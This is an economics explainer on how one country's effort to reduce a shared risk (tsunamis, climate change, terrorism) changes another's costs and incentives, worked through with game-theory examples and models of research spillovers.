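# Cost Spillovers Between Countries in Reducing a Shared Risk

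## Shared risks, free-riding and costs that depend on others

Some dangers, such as climate change, epidemics and tsunamis, cross borders. When one country spends money or labour on reducing such a danger, part of the benefit goes to the other countries that face it. Economists usually expect countries to do too little about these dangers, because each weighs only its own benefits against its own costs. One country's work can also change what the same work costs another, for instance by producing a design that the other can copy. A cost spillover is such a change in a country's cost of effort, where "effort" means whatever a country spends or does to reduce the shared risk.

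A reduction in a shared risk is a public good. Chin (2021), in *What Are Global Public Goods?*, an explainer for the International Monetary Fund, defines public goods as nonexcludable, meaning available to everyone, and nonrival, meaning that one person's enjoyment leaves no less for others. Fireworks are a local public good, since anyone within sight can watch, and defence is a national one. A global public good has the same properties across borders. A country that makes a worldwide disaster less likely cannot exclude other countries from the benefit, and their added safety does not reduce its own.

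Goods like this create an incentive to free-ride, which means enjoying the good while leaving others to produce it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives three conditions that together create this incentive. Each member's benefit depends mainly on what the others contribute, a contribution probably costs the member more than it returns to that member, and one member's decision has little effect on what the others do. A contribution can be money, labour or restraint, as when nations limit their emissions. Free-riding is harder to avoid in larger groups. David Hume observed in 1739–40 that two neighbours can easily agree to drain a meadow they share, while a thousand people cannot, because each "seeks a pretext to free himself of the trouble and expense". Free-riding still arises between two countries, although cooperation is easier with so few parties.

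### A two-country example

Suppose two countries lie on opposite shores of an ocean that produces tsunamis. Either can place warning buoys, and both receive the signal from every buoy. Each buoy saves each country $6 million in damage, whoever paid for it, and the ocean is wide enough that this saving stays the same however many buoys there are. A country starts with its easiest site, where a buoy costs $1 million, and each later buoy costs $2 million more than the one before. The marginal cost, which is the cost of the next unit of effort, therefore rises.

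A government that counts only its own country's savings buys a buoy whenever the price is below $6 million. It stops at three because the fourth costs $7 million. Three buoys are its best response, meaning the effort that serves it best given what the other country does. The other government makes the same calculation and also stops at three. The result is a Nash equilibrium, because each country is giving its best response and so cannot gain by changing course alone.

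The fourth buoy would have saved the two countries $12 million in total and cost $7 million. Counting both countries' savings, it is worth each country adding buoys up to the sixth, which costs $11 million, but not the seventh, which costs $13 million. Six each is therefore the joint optimum, the effort that maximises the countries' combined net benefit. The free-riding gap is the joint optimum minus the equilibrium effort, which here is three buoys per country. The table gives one country's net gain in millions of dollars.

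| | The other places 3 | The other places 6 |
|---|---|---|
| It places 3 | 27 | 45 |
| It places 6 | 18 | 36 |

Each country does better with three buoys than with six, whatever the other does. It gains $27 million rather than $18 million if the other has three, and $45 million rather than $36 million if the other has six. Yet both would gain more with six each ($36 million) than with three each ($27 million). This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries still provide buoys and pay for them in full, but each ignores the $6 million that every further buoy would save the other.

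### When one country's effort changes what the other wants to do

In the buoy example, the best response is three buoys however many the other country places, which is unusual. In a smaller ocean, the buoys would start to duplicate one another, each extra one would be worth less, and a country whose neighbour had placed six might settle for two. Efforts are strategic substitutes when more effort by one country makes the other want to do less. They are strategic complements when more effort by one makes the other want to do more, which could happen if the first country's orders brought down the price of buoys. Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer coined the two terms in a 1985 paper on competing firms.

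CORE Econ's textbook treatment, *Modelling the global climate change problem*, reduces climate policy to a game between two large countries, labelled China and the US, which can each restrict emissions or carry on as usual. It uses three sets of hypothetical payoffs, which give three different games. The first is a prisoner's dilemma, where carrying on is best for each country whatever the other does. In the second, each country wants to match the other, so their efforts are complements. This game has two equilibria, one where both restrict and one where neither does, and countries that expect the worst of each other can get stuck in the one where neither restricts. The third game is hawk–dove, also known as chicken. Both countries dread a catastrophe, but each would much prefer the other to restrict emissions to prevent it. Their efforts are substitutes, and in equilibrium one country restricts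 and the other does not. Joint payoffs in this game are highest when both restrict, but that outcome is not an equilibrium.

All of these games treat a country as a single person, which hides differences between individuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that climate change is a free rider problem between nations that persist through time, but not between individuals, because today's old and rich people pass most of the harm from their emissions to people who are young or not yet born, and so do not end up worse off themselves. The simplification is still useful for studying how one government's spending affects another's.

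### Two kinds of spillover

One country's effort can affect another in two ways. It can lower the danger the other faces, which is a benefit spillover, such as the $6 million per buoy. It can also change what the other pays for its own effort, which is a cost spillover. A country that never places a buoy still receives the benefit spillover but gains nothing from the cost spillover.

Some cost spillovers lower only a country's total cost, while others also lower its marginal cost. Only the second kind changes its best response. Suppose a neighbour gives the country a finished survey of the sea floor that it would otherwise have bought for $1 million. The country saves that money but still stops at three buoys, because the fourth still costs $7 million. If the neighbour's work instead takes a quarter off the price of every buoy, the fourth costs $5.25 million and the country buys it.

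The literature often uses "spillover" for both benefits and costs. *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models* (Cooper and John, 1988) is a paper on why economies get stuck with high unemployment. It defines a spillover as any effect of one player's action on another's payoff, and distinguishes this from strategic complementarity, which is an effect on the other's best choice. The distinction is needed because a positive spillover, such as the sea-floor survey, can leave the neighbour's choice unchanged.

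### How one country's effort lowers another's cost

Knowledge is the most obvious channel for cost spillovers, since a second user rarely has to pay to discover it again. Volvo Group's *The three points that saved one million lives* recounts that the Volvo engineer Nils Bohlin perfected the three-point car safety belt in 1959, and that the company let the rest of the industry use the patent for free. Other carmakers avoided the cost of inventing the belt but still had to buy and fit one for every seat. Their saving also depended on Volvo's consent. Owners of knowledge can limit such spillovers, since a patent holder can charge for its use and a government can keep a method secret.

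Equipment gets cheaper with scale and experience. A large early buyer lets manufacturers spread the cost of a factory over more units and learn to waste less, so later buyers pay less. Home smoke alarms became cheap and common in roughly this way. A single device could cost hundreds of dollars in the 1960s, according to *Driving residential smoke alarm adoption (1970s)*, an account by NIST, the US government's standards institute. Mass production of the first practical battery-powered model for homes began in 1975, and IEEE Spectrum's *The Consumer Electronics Hall of Fame* puts the share of US homes with an alarm at a little under 10% at the end of that year. By 2000 it was at least 92%. Scale is only part of the explanation. NIST gives most of the credit to research and standards, including a product standard published in 1974 and test fires in condemned houses that showed where to mount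 the alarms. Research and standards are forms of reusable knowledge, and in practice their effect is hard to separate from that of scale.

The other way to cut a neighbour's cost is to reduce the hazard that reaches it. A town that draws drinking water from a river has less silt to remove if people upstream keep their soil on the land. *Production Costs, Inefficiency, and Source Water Quality* (Price, Renzetti and colleagues) estimates an elasticity of 0.1 between production cost and turbidity, the cloudiness of the incoming water, for municipal water plants in Canada (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.14). Water that is 10% cloudier goes with costs about 1% higher. The effect is clear but modest. If the same relation held for large changes, halving the cloudiness would save about 7%.

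Upstream soil protection produces both kinds of spillover. *The Effects of Source Water Quality on Drinking Water Treatment Costs* (Price and Heberling, 2018), a review of studies like the Canadian one, mentions two reasons for interest in such protection: lower health risks, which are a benefit spillover, and avoided spending at treatment plants, which is a cost spillover. Cleaner river water makes further treatment cheaper but also less necessary, so the downstream town may end up treating its water more or less than before.

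### How one country's effort raises another's cost

One country's effort can also raise another's costs. After a storm, two towns that want the same few roofers bid up their wages, and every roof costs both towns more. Countries that compete for a small pool of specialists or a scarce material raise each other's costs in the same way. Their efforts are substitutes on the cost side, since the more specialists one country hires, the more expensive the next one becomes and the fewer the other country wants.

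Reducing a hazard in one place can move it to another. A town that raises its flood wall sends more water towards the town on the opposite bank, which then needs a higher, more expensive wall to be as safe as it was. The spillover is negative because the second town is worse off. Its best response may still be to build higher, which gives the first town a reason to raise its own wall again. Cooper and John conclude that in games with negative spillovers, all the players would prefer some common level of action lower than any equilibrium. The free-riding gap is then negative, and both towns spend too much on their walls.

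### Whether cheaper effort closes the gap

If a country in the buoy example can buy at half price once the other has placed at least six, there are two equilibria. If each country expects the other to stop at three, each faces the full price and stops at three. If each expects the other to place six, the sixth buoy costs $5.5 million and the seventh $6.5 million, so each places six. The second equilibrium has twice as many buoys and a net gain of $54 million per country, compared with $27 million in the first.

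Free-riding persists, though. At half price the joint optimum is twelve buoys each, worth $72 million to each country. The lower price raised the number of buoys each country chooses on its own, but it raised the joint optimum by more, so the gap grew from three buoys per country to six.

Cooper and John prove that, when players are identical, strategic complementarity is necessary for several equilibria to exist but does not guarantee them. If each player gains when the others do more, equilibria with more action are better for everyone, but even in the best one, all players would be better off if they all did more by some common amount. Complementarity changes how much each player chooses to do, but players still ignore the gains to others. A cost spillover adds to those gains, because a country that lowers its neighbour's price is not rewarded for the saving.

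The conclusion reverses if the size of the ocean changes. Suppose twelve buoys cover it completely, so a thirteenth is useless. At full price the countries still stop at three each, half of what they jointly need. At half price, if each expects the other to place six, they place twelve between them and the gap closes. This happens because the joint optimum cannot exceed twelve, and at half price self-interest alone can lead the countries to reach it.

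CORE Econ describes real cases that lean this way. It attributes the success of the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, partly to well-developed alternatives to the chemicals it restricts and partly to benefits that were clearer, relative to costs, for large industrial countries. It also notes that renewable energy is now the cheapest option in some regions, where restricting emissions no longer costs more than carrying on. Neither case shows what happens when the danger has no such ceiling, or when costs fall only part of the way. If one country's effort makes another's cheaper, does free-riding end, or do both countries do more but still too little?

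## Theory: one effort choice with linked costs

Usually both countries do more but still too little, and a general version of the buoy example shows why. Two identical countries each choose one level of effort, x for the home country and y for its neighbour. The home country's payoff is

B(x + y) − C(x, y)

where B is its benefit and C its cost. The benefit depends on total effort, because a unit of effort makes the home country equally safe whoever pays for it. The cost depends mainly on the home country's own effort, and the cost spillover enters through y. The neighbour's payoff is the mirror image, B(x + y) − C(y, x). Research and the work that uses it count as one decision here, although in practice a country can choose them separately.

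The results depend on how the benefit B and the cost C change when one country does a little more. A prime on B marks the change in benefit. A subscript 1 on C marks the change in cost when the home country does more, and a subscript 2 marks the change when the neighbour does more.

| Symbol | Meaning for the home country | Value in the buoy example |
|---|---|---|
| B′ | What one more unit of effort by either country is worth | $6 million |
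| B″ | How that worth changes as total effort grows | 0 |
| C₁ | Marginal cost | $1 million, $3 million, and so on |
| C₁₁ | How fast marginal cost rises with its own effort | $2 million per buoy |
| C₂ | External cost effect: the change in its total cost when the neighbour does more | 0 |
| C₁₂ | Cross-partial cost effect: the change in its marginal cost when the neighbour does more | 0 |

### How a country responds to its neighbour

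The home country adds effort until the next unit costs as much as it is worth, which means B′ = C₁. Suppose the neighbour now raises its effort by a small amount dy, and the home country adjusts its own by dx. The marginal benefit changes by B″(dx + dy), and the marginal cost changes by C₁₁dx + C₁₂dy. At the new best response the two are equal again, so the changes must be equal too. Solving for dx/dy gives the slope of the best response:

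dx/dy = (B″ − C₁₂) / (C₁₁ − B″)

The denominator is positive whenever the home country is at a true maximum, so the numerator determines the sign of the fraction. B″ is normally negative because the neighbour's effort has already removed part of the danger, which makes a further unit worth less and gives the home country a reason to do less. A negative C₁₂ gives it a reason to do more, because the neighbour's effort has also made the next unit cheaper. Efforts are strategic complements only if the second effect outweighs the first. If a neighbour's new buoy lowers the value of the next one by $100,000 and its price by $60,000, the home country has less reason to buy than before.

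The formula is a special case of Cooper and John's, which divides the effect of others' actions on a player's marginal payoff by the rate at which that marginal payoff falls as the player does more. They also show that multiple equilibria can exist only if the slope is at least one at some point. This condition is much stronger than complementarity, and it matters for treaties whose costs fall as members join.

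Without a cost spillover, C₁₂ is zero and the slope lies between −1 and 0, so the home country offsets part of what its neighbour does. Copeland and Taylor (2005), in *Free trade and global warming*, reach the same result for countries that do not trade with each other. When the rest of the world cuts its emissions, a country emits more, but world emissions still fall. If marginal cost is constant, the slope reaches −1 and the home country cancels its neighbour's effort completely.

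### Whether effort is too low or too high

The slope shows which way a country moves, but it does not show whether the equilibrium is any good. To find that out, start at the equilibrium and let the neighbour do slightly more. The neighbour's own payoff hardly changes, because it was already at its best point and a small step away from a maximum costs almost nothing. The home country gains B′ and its costs change by C₂, so the countries' joint payoff changes by B′ − C₂. Effort is therefore too low when B′ exceeds C₂ and too high when C₂ exceeds B′. (This test looks only at small changes, but it also gives the sign of the free-riding gap as long as the joint payoff has a single peak.)

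If the neighbour's effort lowers the home country's costs, C₂ is negative and effort is too low, as with the half-price buoys. The ocean that twelve buoys cover completely is an exception because the benefit of adding buoys drops abruptly to zero after the twelfth, while the test assumes that it declines smoothly.

At equilibrium B′ equals C₁, so countries over-provide effort only if C₂ exceeds C₁, meaning that another unit of effort by the neighbour costs the home country more than another unit of its own. Competition for scarce specialists does not meet this condition. When the neighbour hires one more, wages rise a little and the home country pays the rise on everyone it employs. When the home country hires one more itself, it pays the same rise plus the new specialist's wage. Bidding up a shared price can therefore shrink the free-riding gap, but it cannot by itself cause over-provision.

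Whether countries do too little or too much depends on C₂, the effect of a neighbour's effort on a country's total cost, and not on C₁₂, the effect on the cost of the country's next unit. C₁₂ affects how the country responds to the neighbour's effort. The two have the same sign when that effort leaves fixed costs unchanged, because total cost can then change only through the cost of each unit. When fixed costs do change, the signs can differ. For example, a finished sea-floor survey that a neighbour gives away lowers a country's total cost but not the cost of its next unit, so C₂ is negative and C₁₂ is zero.

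### A worked example

Let the benefit be B = 24X − X²/2, where X is total effort, so each extra unit is worth a little less than the one before (B″ = −1). Let the home country's cost be C = 3x² − sxy, where x is its own effort, y is its neighbour's, and s measures the cost spillover. The neighbour's effort makes the home country's effort cheaper when s is positive and more expensive when s is negative. There is no fixed cost, so C₁₂ (which is −s) and C₂ (which is −sx) have the same sign. The cost formula is sensible only while the two efforts are fairly close. With s = 2, for example, the home country's cost is negative if its neighbour's effort is more than one and a half times its own.

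When both countries choose effort x, marginal benefit is 24 − 2x and marginal cost is (6 − s)x. Setting these equal gives an equilibrium effort of 24/(8 − s). Each country's payoff is then 48x − (5 − s)x², which is highest at x = 24/(5 − s), the joint optimum. The table gives the results for three values of s, in arbitrary units.

| | s = −2 (neighbour raises cost) | s = 0 (no cost spillover) | s = 2 (neighbour lowers cost) |
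|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of best response | −3/7 | −1/7 | +1/7 |
| Equilibrium effort per country | 2.4 | 3 | 4 |
| Joint optimum per country | 3.43 | 4.8 | 8 |
| Free-riding gap | 1.03 | 1.8 | 4 |
| Payoff per country at equilibrium | 74.9 | 99 | 144 |
| Payoff per country at the joint optimum | 82.3 | 115.2 | 192 |
| Gain per country from coordinating | 7.4 | 16.2 | 48 |

A helpful spillover raises equilibrium effort by a third, from 3 to 4, but raises the joint optimum by two-thirds, from 4.8 to 8. Equilibrium effort therefore falls from 62.5% of the optimum to 50%. With no cost spillover, each country ignores a benefit of 18 to the other when deciding whether to add one more unit of effort. With s = 2, it ignores a benefit of 16 and a cost saving of 8, a total of 24.

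The spillover still benefits both countries. It raises each one's payoff from 99 to 144 without any agreement, whereas an agreement alone at s = 0 would raise it only to 115.2. Adding an agreement to the spillover raises each payoff by another 48, about three times the gain from an agreement without the spillover. In this example, cheaper effort and coordination therefore make each other more valuable.

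When s is between 0 and 1, the neighbour's effort lowers the home country's cost of effort, but the slope is still negative because the diminishing benefit has a larger effect. At s = 0.5, for example, the slope is −1/14 and equilibrium effort is 3.2. Both countries do more than they would without the spillover, although each still does less when the other does more. The slope measures only this reaction to the neighbour's effort, not how the spillover changes equilibrium effort.

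At s = −2, each country's effort raises the other's costs, yet both countries still make less effort than is jointly optimal. As s becomes more negative, the equilibrium moves closer to the joint optimum but never passes it.

Cooper and John prove that strategic complementarity is also what makes small shocks grow. Suppose an election makes one country want one more unit of effort, whatever its neighbour does. The neighbour reacts, the first country reacts to that, and total effort rises by 1/(1 − slope), which is 1.17 units at s = 2, 0.88 at s = 0 and 0.7 at s = −2. The same election therefore raises total effort by about two-thirds more where costs fall (s = 2) than where they rise (s = −2).

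### Over-provision through diverted risk

Now suppose that there is no spillover on marginal cost (s = 0), but that each unit of the neighbour's effort shifts some of the danger to the home country and causes damage of 30 there. The home country's cost becomes 3x² + 30y. Its own effort does not affect the added term, so C₁₂ is zero, its best response does not change, and equilibrium effort stays at 3. The joint optimum falls from 4.8 to 1.8, which is below equilibrium effort because another unit of the neighbour's effort at equilibrium brings the home country a benefit of 18 and a cost of 30. The free-riding gap is −1.2, and each country's payoff is 9 at equilibrium and 16.2 at the joint optimum.

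With the helpful spillover added back, each country's cost is 3x² − 2xy + 30y. The neighbour's effort now lowers the cost of each unit of a country's own effort. The slope is +1/7, so each country does more when the other does more. They end at 4 each, although 3 would be best for both.

Defences against terrorism come close to this last case. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2023), in *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies*, model two governments that choose their defences at the same time. A terrorist group then divides its resources between the two countries so that the last unit does as much for its aims in one as in the other. When one country adds guards, attacks there become less productive, and the group moves part of its effort across the border. The second country suffers more attacks, which is an external cost. Its own next guard also becomes more valuable, so it adds guards too.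 Bandyopadhyay and Sandler prove that defences are strategic complements in this way when the countries are not too different.

A country's cost in the notation above can include damage from attacks. The neighbour's defences then raise the country's total cost (C₂ is positive) but lower the net cost of its own next unit of defence (C₁₂ is negative). In this model the two countries defend themselves too much, although anyone judging by the sign of C₁₂ would conclude that they defend themselves too little.

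There is reasonable evidence that defences divert attacks. After US and other airports began installing metal detectors in January 1973, hijackings dropped sharply over the next three years, while other kinds of hostage-taking rose greatly. Stronger security at US embassies in the 1970s and 1980s coincided with fewer attacks on embassy grounds and more attacks on diplomats elsewhere. These are shifts between targets, though, and the theory needs a shift between countries. As evidence of that, Bandyopadhyay and Sandler cite a move of terrorism from rich to poorer countries after the security upgrades that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. Enders and Sandler (2012) add, in the book chapter *International Cooperation*, that most attacks on US interests happen outside the United States, where defences are weaker. This fits diversion, but attacks abroad may also be easier for other reasons,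 such as distance, and these patterns do not measure how much damage one country's defences do to another.

Whether a country defends itself too much or too little also depends on whose losses its government counts. Sandler and Siqueira (2006), in *Global terrorism*, find that a country defends itself too much when only its people and property at home are at risk, and too little when terrorism is globalised and its citizens and property abroad are at risk as well. Defences at home also protect foreign residents, as *Collective versus unilateral responses to terrorism* points out, so B′ is larger for the other country than it first appears. A country with many citizens abroad also suffers some of the losses from the attacks it diverts.

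Measures against the group itself, such as raids on its camps or arrests of its members, weaken it for everyone. They are therefore an ordinary public good with no cost spillover, and the theory predicts that countries will do too little of them. If marginal cost is constant, the slope is −1, and Bandyopadhyay and Sandler show that the country with more to gain then does all the work. That country need not be better at it. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler also describe an earlier model of theirs in which a country that is worse at attacking the group still does it alone, because it is even worse at defending itself.

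Governments can usually choose between defence and action against the group, and the incentives favour defence because much of the benefit of a guard goes to the country that pays for it. Arce and Sandler (2005) find in *Counterterrorism* that targeted governments end up with too much defence and too little action, although all of them would be better off if they shifted effort from defence to action.

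### What changes when one country moves first

So far each country has taken the other's effort as fixed. Suppose instead that the home country commits first and its neighbour then responds. Near the equilibrium, a little more effort has almost no direct effect on the home country's payoff. But each extra unit changes the neighbour's effort by the slope of its response, and each unit of that change adds B′ − C₂ to the home country's payoff. The home country's incentive to depart from its equilibrium effort is therefore the slope multiplied by B′ − C₂.

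When effort is too low, B′ − C₂ is positive, so a first mover does more if the slope is positive, because the neighbour will follow, and less if the slope is negative, because the neighbour will fill part of the gap.

| | s = −2 | s = 0 | s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort of each when both move at once | 2.4 | 3 | 4 |
| Leader's effort | 1.06 | 2.62 | 4.51 |
| Follower's effort | 2.97 | 3.05 | 4.07 |
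| Total when both move at once | 4.8 | 6 | 8 |
| Total when one leads | 4.04 | 5.67 | 8.58 |

Leadership thus worsens under-provision at s = −2 and s = 0, and eases it at s = 2. At s = 0 the leader gets 99.5 and the follower 92.1, compared with 99 each when they move together, so each country would like to be the first to commit to doing little. At s = 2 both gain when one leads, but the follower gets 156.1 and the leader only 144.9. Each would therefore rather follow, and a country that is willing to lead may wait in the hope that the other will go first.

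Charities face a version of this problem at s = 0. A known result is that a charity whose donors care only about the total raised will not announce gifts as they come in, because an early donor could then give less and leave the rest to later ones. Real charities routinely do announce gifts. In *Why charities announce donations*, Romano and Yildirim (2001) seek to explain this by considering donors who also care about things other than the total. Countries may likewise have motives for following a leader beyond those in the payoff above.

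If effort is too high, B′ − C₂ is negative and the leader's incentive reverses. In the last example, where the neighbour's effort makes each unit cheaper but diverts danger, the leader chooses 3.87 instead of 4 because the follower will then also do less and divert less danger. The same contrast appears in the terrorism literature. Sandler and Siqueira find that leader–follower behaviour tends to reduce the inefficiency in defence, which is over-provided and complementary, and to worsen it in attacks on the terrorist group, which are under-provided and substitutable. The leader does less in both cases.

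Economists have debated leadership most in climate policy. Golombek and Hoel (2004), in *Unilateral emission reductions when there are cross-country technology spillovers*, show that when technology responds to policy and spreads across borders, one country's cut in emissions may lead others to emit less, rather than undo the cut, which is the standard worry. Schwerhoff (2013) gives a fuller list of ways a leader can lower followers' costs and risks: it can show which policies work, supply technology and reveal what environmental policy really costs. The paper also names two mechanisms that do not involve costs, a sense of fairness and the signal that a leader's action sends about how much the goal is worth. A later survey, *Leadership in Climate Change Mitigation* (Schwerhoff, Kornek and colleagues, 2018), covers reactions that raise emissions abroad as well as ones that lower them. The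 quadratic example covers only the cost channel, so it probably understates the case for leading where followers are unsure whether the effort is worthwhile.

### Complementary efforts without a cost spillover

Countries can also encourage each other when no cost spills over. Besley and Dixit (2019), in *Environmental catastrophes and mitigation policies in a multiregion world*, calculate how much regions would pay to reduce the risk of climate catastrophes. In their model, the chance of a catastrophe in any year depends on the world's stock of greenhouse gases. This chance is close to zero at today's stock, rises as the stock grows, and levels off near certainty. Each catastrophe costs a region twice its annual GDP. Besley and Dixit base this figure on Hurricane Katrina, which cost New Orleans about 147% of a year's GDP in lost output and capital spending.

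They divide the world into China, the United States, Europe and the rest, and ask what each would pay, as a share of GDP every year, to slow the growth of emissions from 3% a year to 2.1%. The answer depends on who takes part:

| Who slows emissions | What it is worth, in % of annual GDP |
|---|---|
| All four regions | 3.3 to each |
| Every region except the United States | 2.7 to each |
| The United States, joining the other three | 0.6 extra to the United States |
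| The United States or China, acting alone | 0.4 to the region that acts |

The US cut is worth 0.6% of GDP to the United States when the others also cut and 0.4% when they do not. Besley and Dixit conclude that the regions' efforts are strategic complements. In their model, one region's cuts do not make another's cheaper, so C₁₂ is zero and the complementarity comes entirely from the benefit side. The slope formula allows for this because its numerator can be positive when B″ is positive.

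The cuts are complements because the risk curve flattens in its upper part. If the stock of greenhouse gases is heading for a level at which catastrophe is almost certain, one region's cut barely lowers the risk. If the other regions are cutting too, the stock is smaller, the curve is steeper and the same cut lowers the risk more. On the lower part of the curve, where it bends upwards, the opposite holds, so cuts would be substitutes. Besley and Dixit say that complementarity does not seem to be a general feature of their model and that it comes from the parameters they chose.

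Regions also still have an incentive to free-ride. The United States would gain 2.7% of GDP from the other regions' cuts without paying for any of its own, about 80% of what it would gain from full participation. Joining would add another 0.6%, or roughly $90 billion a year, so it would join only if its cut cost less than that, even though the cut is worth far more to the world as a whole. The regions encourage each other to cut but still do too little, as at s = 2 in the worked example, though for an unrelated reason.

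The exact percentages deserve less weight than the pattern. They measure willingness to pay for a cut of one fixed size, not the effort the regions would choose in equilibrium, and they vary a good deal with the assumptions. For example, if a catastrophe costs the United States and Europe one year's GDP and the other two regions three years' GDP, the United States and Europe would be willing to pay about 1.7% for a cut by all four regions, and the other two about 5%.

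Trade can also make countries' efforts complementary. Copeland and Taylor split a country's response to emission cuts abroad into three parts. Two of them raise its emissions. The country free-rides on the cleaner air, and it makes more of the polluting goods that other countries have stopped making, which economists call carbon leakage. The third is an income effect. Polluting goods become scarcer and more expensive, so a country that exports them grows richer and wants a cleaner environment. If this effect is large enough, a poor country cuts its own emissions out of self-interest after rich countries have cut theirs, without any obligation to do so. This would look much like a country following a leader because clean technology had become cheaper.

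## Theory: research that spreads between countries

A country can pay for research into cleaner power stations without building any, or build them from foreign designs without doing any research. The worked example above treated research and emission cuts as one effort, but when countries choose them separately, either can be too low or too high on its own.

Heal and Tarui (2008), in *Technology Diffusion, Abatement Cost, and Transboundary Pollution*, model a number of identical countries that each choose research and emissions at the same time. (The paper appeared in a journal in 2010 as *Investment and emission control under technology and pollution externalities*.) The knowledge a country can use, z, is its own research plus a fraction λ of everyone else's:

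z = own research + λ × (research by all other countries)

The fraction λ is the spillover share. When λ is 0, research helps only the country that pays for it, and when λ is 1, it helps every country equally. If ten countries each do 5 units of research, each can use 5 units of knowledge when λ is 0, 27.5 when it is 0.5 and 50 when it is 1.

Each country minimizes the sum of its research costs, the cost of its emission cuts, and its damage from the world's total emissions. Knowledge lowers the total cost of any given cut.

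Countries now free-ride in two ways, because each ignores both the damage its emissions cuts spare the others and the money its research saves them. These ignored savings grow with λ. At the same levels of knowledge and emissions cuts, a unit of research is worth 1 + (N − 1)λ times as much to all N countries together as to the one that pays for it. With ten countries and λ = 0.5, it is worth 5.5 times as much.

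### What research does to the next cut

The two kinds of free-riding interact because the value of research depends on how much a country cuts. Heal and Tarui's main result covers three cases that differ in how research changes the marginal cost of a cut.

Research usually lowers marginal cost. A better solar cell saves money on every panel, so it is worth most to a country that installs many. Countries that ignore the damage their emissions do to each other install too few panels, so research is worth less to them than it should be. They therefore do too little research even when λ is 0 and none of it spreads to other countries. A positive λ gives them another reason to do too little, so research and emission cuts are both too low at every λ.

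Some research saves the same amount however much a country cuts, as the sea-floor survey did for buoys. If λ is 0, countries do the right amount of this research but still cut too little. If λ is positive, they also do too little of the research.

Some research lowers the total cost of a cut but raises its marginal cost, for example by replacing a technology that is expensive to set up and cheap to run with one that is cheap to set up and expensive to run. The new technology saves less the more a country cuts, so countries that cut too little overvalue it. When λ is small, they therefore do too much of this research. When λ is large, they do too little, because the savings they ignore in other countries outweigh the overvaluation.

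| Effect of research on the marginal cost of a cut | λ = 0 | λ small | λ large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowers it | Research and cuts too low | Research and cuts too low | Research and cuts too low |
| No effect | Research right, cuts too low | Research and cuts too low | Research and cuts too low |
| Raises it, but lowers total cost | Research too high, cuts too low | Research too high, cuts too low | Research too low, cuts too low or too high |

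### Carbon capture

Heal and Tarui illustrate the surprising case with carbon capture, which removes carbon dioxide from a coal plant's exhaust and stores it underground. Wind, solar and nuclear power cost a lot to build but almost nothing for each further ton of emissions they avoid. With carbon capture, each ton might cost $5 to capture, $10 to transport and $5 to store. A country would switch to carbon capture only if capture had a lower average cost, but it would then pay $20 for each further ton.

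A hypothetical example shows how this distorts research. Suppose clean power costs a country $100 million to set up plus $1 million for each unit of emissions avoided, while carbon capture would cost $10 million plus $2 million per unit. A country that plans to cut 30 units would save $60 million with capture ($70 million instead of $130 million). If the jointly best cut for that country is 80 units, capture would save only $10 million ($170 million instead of $180 million). If the research needed for capture costs $20 million, a country acting alone pays for it, although it would be a waste of money if every country cut as much as it should.

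The dollar figures per ton are rough guesses from 2008, but the argument depends only on the contrast between high and low running costs. The example is also out of date where renewable energy is now the cheapest option, because carbon capture no longer has the lower average cost that would make a country switch to it.

### A two-country example

Heal and Tarui also work through a case with two countries. Each emits 1/2 if it does nothing, and q is the amount it cuts. The cost of cutting is

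f₀ − 2z + z²/2 + zq + q²/2

The first three terms are the fixed cost, which falls as knowledge grows. The marginal cost of a cut is z + q, so each unit of knowledge raises it by one. Research costs 1.5 per unit, and each country suffers damage of 0.375 times the square of total emissions.

A country does research until the last unit saves as much as it costs, so 2 − (z + q) = 1.5 and z + q = 1/2. It cuts emissions until z + q equals the damage that one more unit of emissions would do to it, which is 1.5 times its emissions when both countries emit the same amount. Emissions are therefore 1/3, the cut is 1/6 and knowledge is 1/3, whatever the value of λ. The research each country does falls from 1/3 when λ is 0 to 1/6 when λ is 1, where it gets the other 1/6 of its knowledge free from the other country.

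At the joint optimum, the marginal cost of a cut equals the damage to both countries, and a unit of research counts 1 + λ times.

| Per country | λ = 0 | λ = 1/2 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research at equilibrium | 1/3 | 2/9 | 1/6 |
| Research at the joint optimum | 1/6 | 5/9 | 7/12 |
| Emissions at equilibrium | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Emissions at the joint optimum | 1/6 | 1/3 | 5/12 |
| Gain from coordinating | 1/24 | 1/8 | 7/24 |

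With no spillover, the countries do twice as much research and emit twice as much as they should. With a full spillover (λ = 1), they do less than a third of the research they should and emit too little. Shared research is so cost-effective in this case that the countries should do a great deal of it, but that research makes each further cut in emissions more expensive, so they should cut less.

At λ = 1/2, emissions are exactly right even though each country does only 40% of the research it should, so looking at emissions alone would miss the shortfall. The gain from coordinating is three times what it was at λ = 0.

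In this example, countries do too much research only if λ is below 1/11, or about 9%. If ten countries face the same costs and damage, λ must be below half of one per cent, because each unit of leaked research then helps nine others. When many countries share a danger, they are therefore likely to do too much research only if they keep nearly all of it to themselves.

The example assumes that a country pays the fixed cost even if it cuts nothing. If a country could avoid that cost by cutting nothing, it would do so (for any f₀ large enough to keep the cost of cutting above zero). The figures therefore apply to countries that must run some kind of clean power system and want a cheaper one, but not to a country that is still deciding whether to start.

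Knowledge stays at 1/3 whatever λ is because each unit of research costs the same. A country then wants a fixed amount of knowledge, so every unit that spills over from its neighbour replaces one it would have paid for. If each extra unit costs more than the last, a higher λ does add some knowledge, but Heal and Tarui prove that each country still does less research of its own. Research efforts are therefore strategic substitutes in their model, even in the usual case where knowledge makes countries cut more.

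### Leakage and the spread of technology

The same spread of research can help emission cuts by reducing carbon leakage, which here means any rise in other countries' emissions in response to one group's cuts. *The case for a Carbon Border Adjustment* (Baudry and Cameron, 2022) describes two channels besides the shift of polluting production abroad. Countries with strict rules burn less fossil fuel, which lowers its world price and encourages others to burn more. Strict rules also push firms to invent cleaner methods, which can then spread to countries without such rules and reduce leakage. According to Baudry and Cameron, European policy debate has dealt mostly with sales lost to foreign rivals and little with inventions.

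Earlier studies of leakage typically took each country's technology as fixed, which rules out the spread of inventions. Golombek and Hoel's model allows for this spread, so one country's cut can lead others to cut too. Whether a follower responds by cutting more or less depends on the two opposing forces in the slope formula above.

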